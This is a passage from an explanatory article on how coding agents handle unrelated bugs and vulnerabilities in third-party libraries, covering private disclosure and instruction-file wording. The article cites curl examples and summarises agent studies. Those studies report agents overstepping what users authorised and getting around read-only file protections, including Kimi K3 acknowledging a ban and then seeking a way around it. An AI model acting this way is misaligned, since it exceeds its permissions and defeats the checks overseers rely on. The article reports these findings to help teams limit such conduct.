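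An example from curl shows why the maintainers needed to see the reports before anyone changed the code. A comment described one of a function's arguments as optional, but the function would crash without it. The tool reported the crash, and the maintainers decided that the argument was required and corrected the comment. An agent that repaired the code instead would have let callers omit the argument, which the maintainers never intended to allow.

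The other example was a security problem Rogers had reported earlier, in curl's support for a method of logging in to file servers. The report was accurate, but the code didn't work for other reasons, so nobody could reach the vulnerability. The maintainers removed the whole feature, so a careful repair would have been wasted.

These reports came from deliberate audits and arrived in large batches. An unrequested finding usually arrives alone and reaches a developer already working on nearby code, so it should be easier to judge. It may still not be worth fifteen minutes of the developer's time. The clinic's developer might reasonably decide that an error of three cents per invoice doesn't justify negotiating a change with the company that maintains the accounting program, and record the error without fixing it.

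### A security flaw in somebody else's library

The procedure is different when the bug is a vulnerability in code that other people maintain. Suppose the clinic creates its invoices with an open-source PDF library. While adding the due date, the agent reads part of the library and notices that a specially written patient name could let an attacker read other files on the server. Many other organisations may use the same library, and a public report would tell attackers about the flaw before the maintainers could fix it.

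Researchers normally report such flaws to the maintainers privately and publish the details once a fix is available. curl's maintainers let only the reporters and the project's security team see the lists of suspected problems, because some might be vulnerabilities. Stenberg also left the details of one confirmed vulnerability out of his article because the project hadn't disclosed it yet.

If the clinic's code is public, an agent could easily reveal the flaw by accident in a pull request comment or a description of the change. The agent should therefore describe the flaw only to the developer, in the private session, and let a person contact the library's maintainers. Many projects list a confidential address for this in their SECURITY.md file. The agent shouldn't send the report itself unless the developer has authorised it. OpenAI's monitor treats uploading potentially sensitive data to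 unapproved services as a serious fault, and details of an unfixed vulnerability are sensitive.

Before reporting the bug, the developer should check whether a newer version of the library already fixes it and reproduce the problem on their own copy. The curl project typically gets two or three security reports a week, and maintainers can't safely ignore them, so an unchecked report adds to their work. The clinic can protect itself in the meantime by rejecting unusual characters in patient names, as long as the description of that change doesn't explain the attack. If the agent can't tell whether a bug is a vulnerability, it should treat it as one so that the developer reports it privately first, because they can't take back a public report.

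### Instructions a team can give

A team can make most of these choices in advance by adding a few lines to the agent's instruction file. For example:

"Do not fix unrelated bugs. List them separately at the end, each with an input, the actual result and the expected result. If you found none, leave the list out. Describe possible security flaws in this session only."

A separate list of bugs lets the developer finish the requested work first, just as Anthropic's label for pre-existing bugs does. Each report is quick to check because it includes the required input and results.

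Nobody appears to have tested this exact instruction, but researchers have tested several related ones. Qu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had authorised. Lim and Neo told agents not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) used a pilot with 40 maintenance tasks to compare agents that were told each file's role in the task with agents that weren't.

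| Instruction | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of what the user has authorised (Qu and colleagues) | Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs | 0.0% |
| A ban on editing read-only files (Lim and Neo) | Three models got around the protection in 87–94 of 100 sessions | Two models never got around it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions |
| A description of each file's role (*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*) | 56 extra edits and 9 acceptable patches | 22 extra edits and 18 acceptable patches |

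Specific limits seem to work better than a general request for small changes. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which such a request barely helped. They also asked agents to review their own finished work for unneeded code. The agents found only 36% of it, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

The 0.0% in the table probably overstates how well a written limit works. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent may only check its actions against the text instead of working out what the user would want, so it might still overstep in cases the text doesn't cover. In one session, Kimi K3 also acknowledged the ban on editing a file and then looked for a way around it. A developer should therefore check which files have changed, even when the instructions set limits.

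All these tests examine what agents do to code or files, not whether requesting a separate list leads to more true reports, more false ones or both. Asking for a specific input should discourage vague suspicions, although agents in the *AnyPoC* tests submitted supposed demonstrations for most of the false reports too. The request could also distract the agent from its main task, as the proactive prompt did in Patel and colleagues' experiment. A team that adopts the instruction can count for a month how many listed bugs it confirms or rejects, and how often the agent still edits unrelated code.
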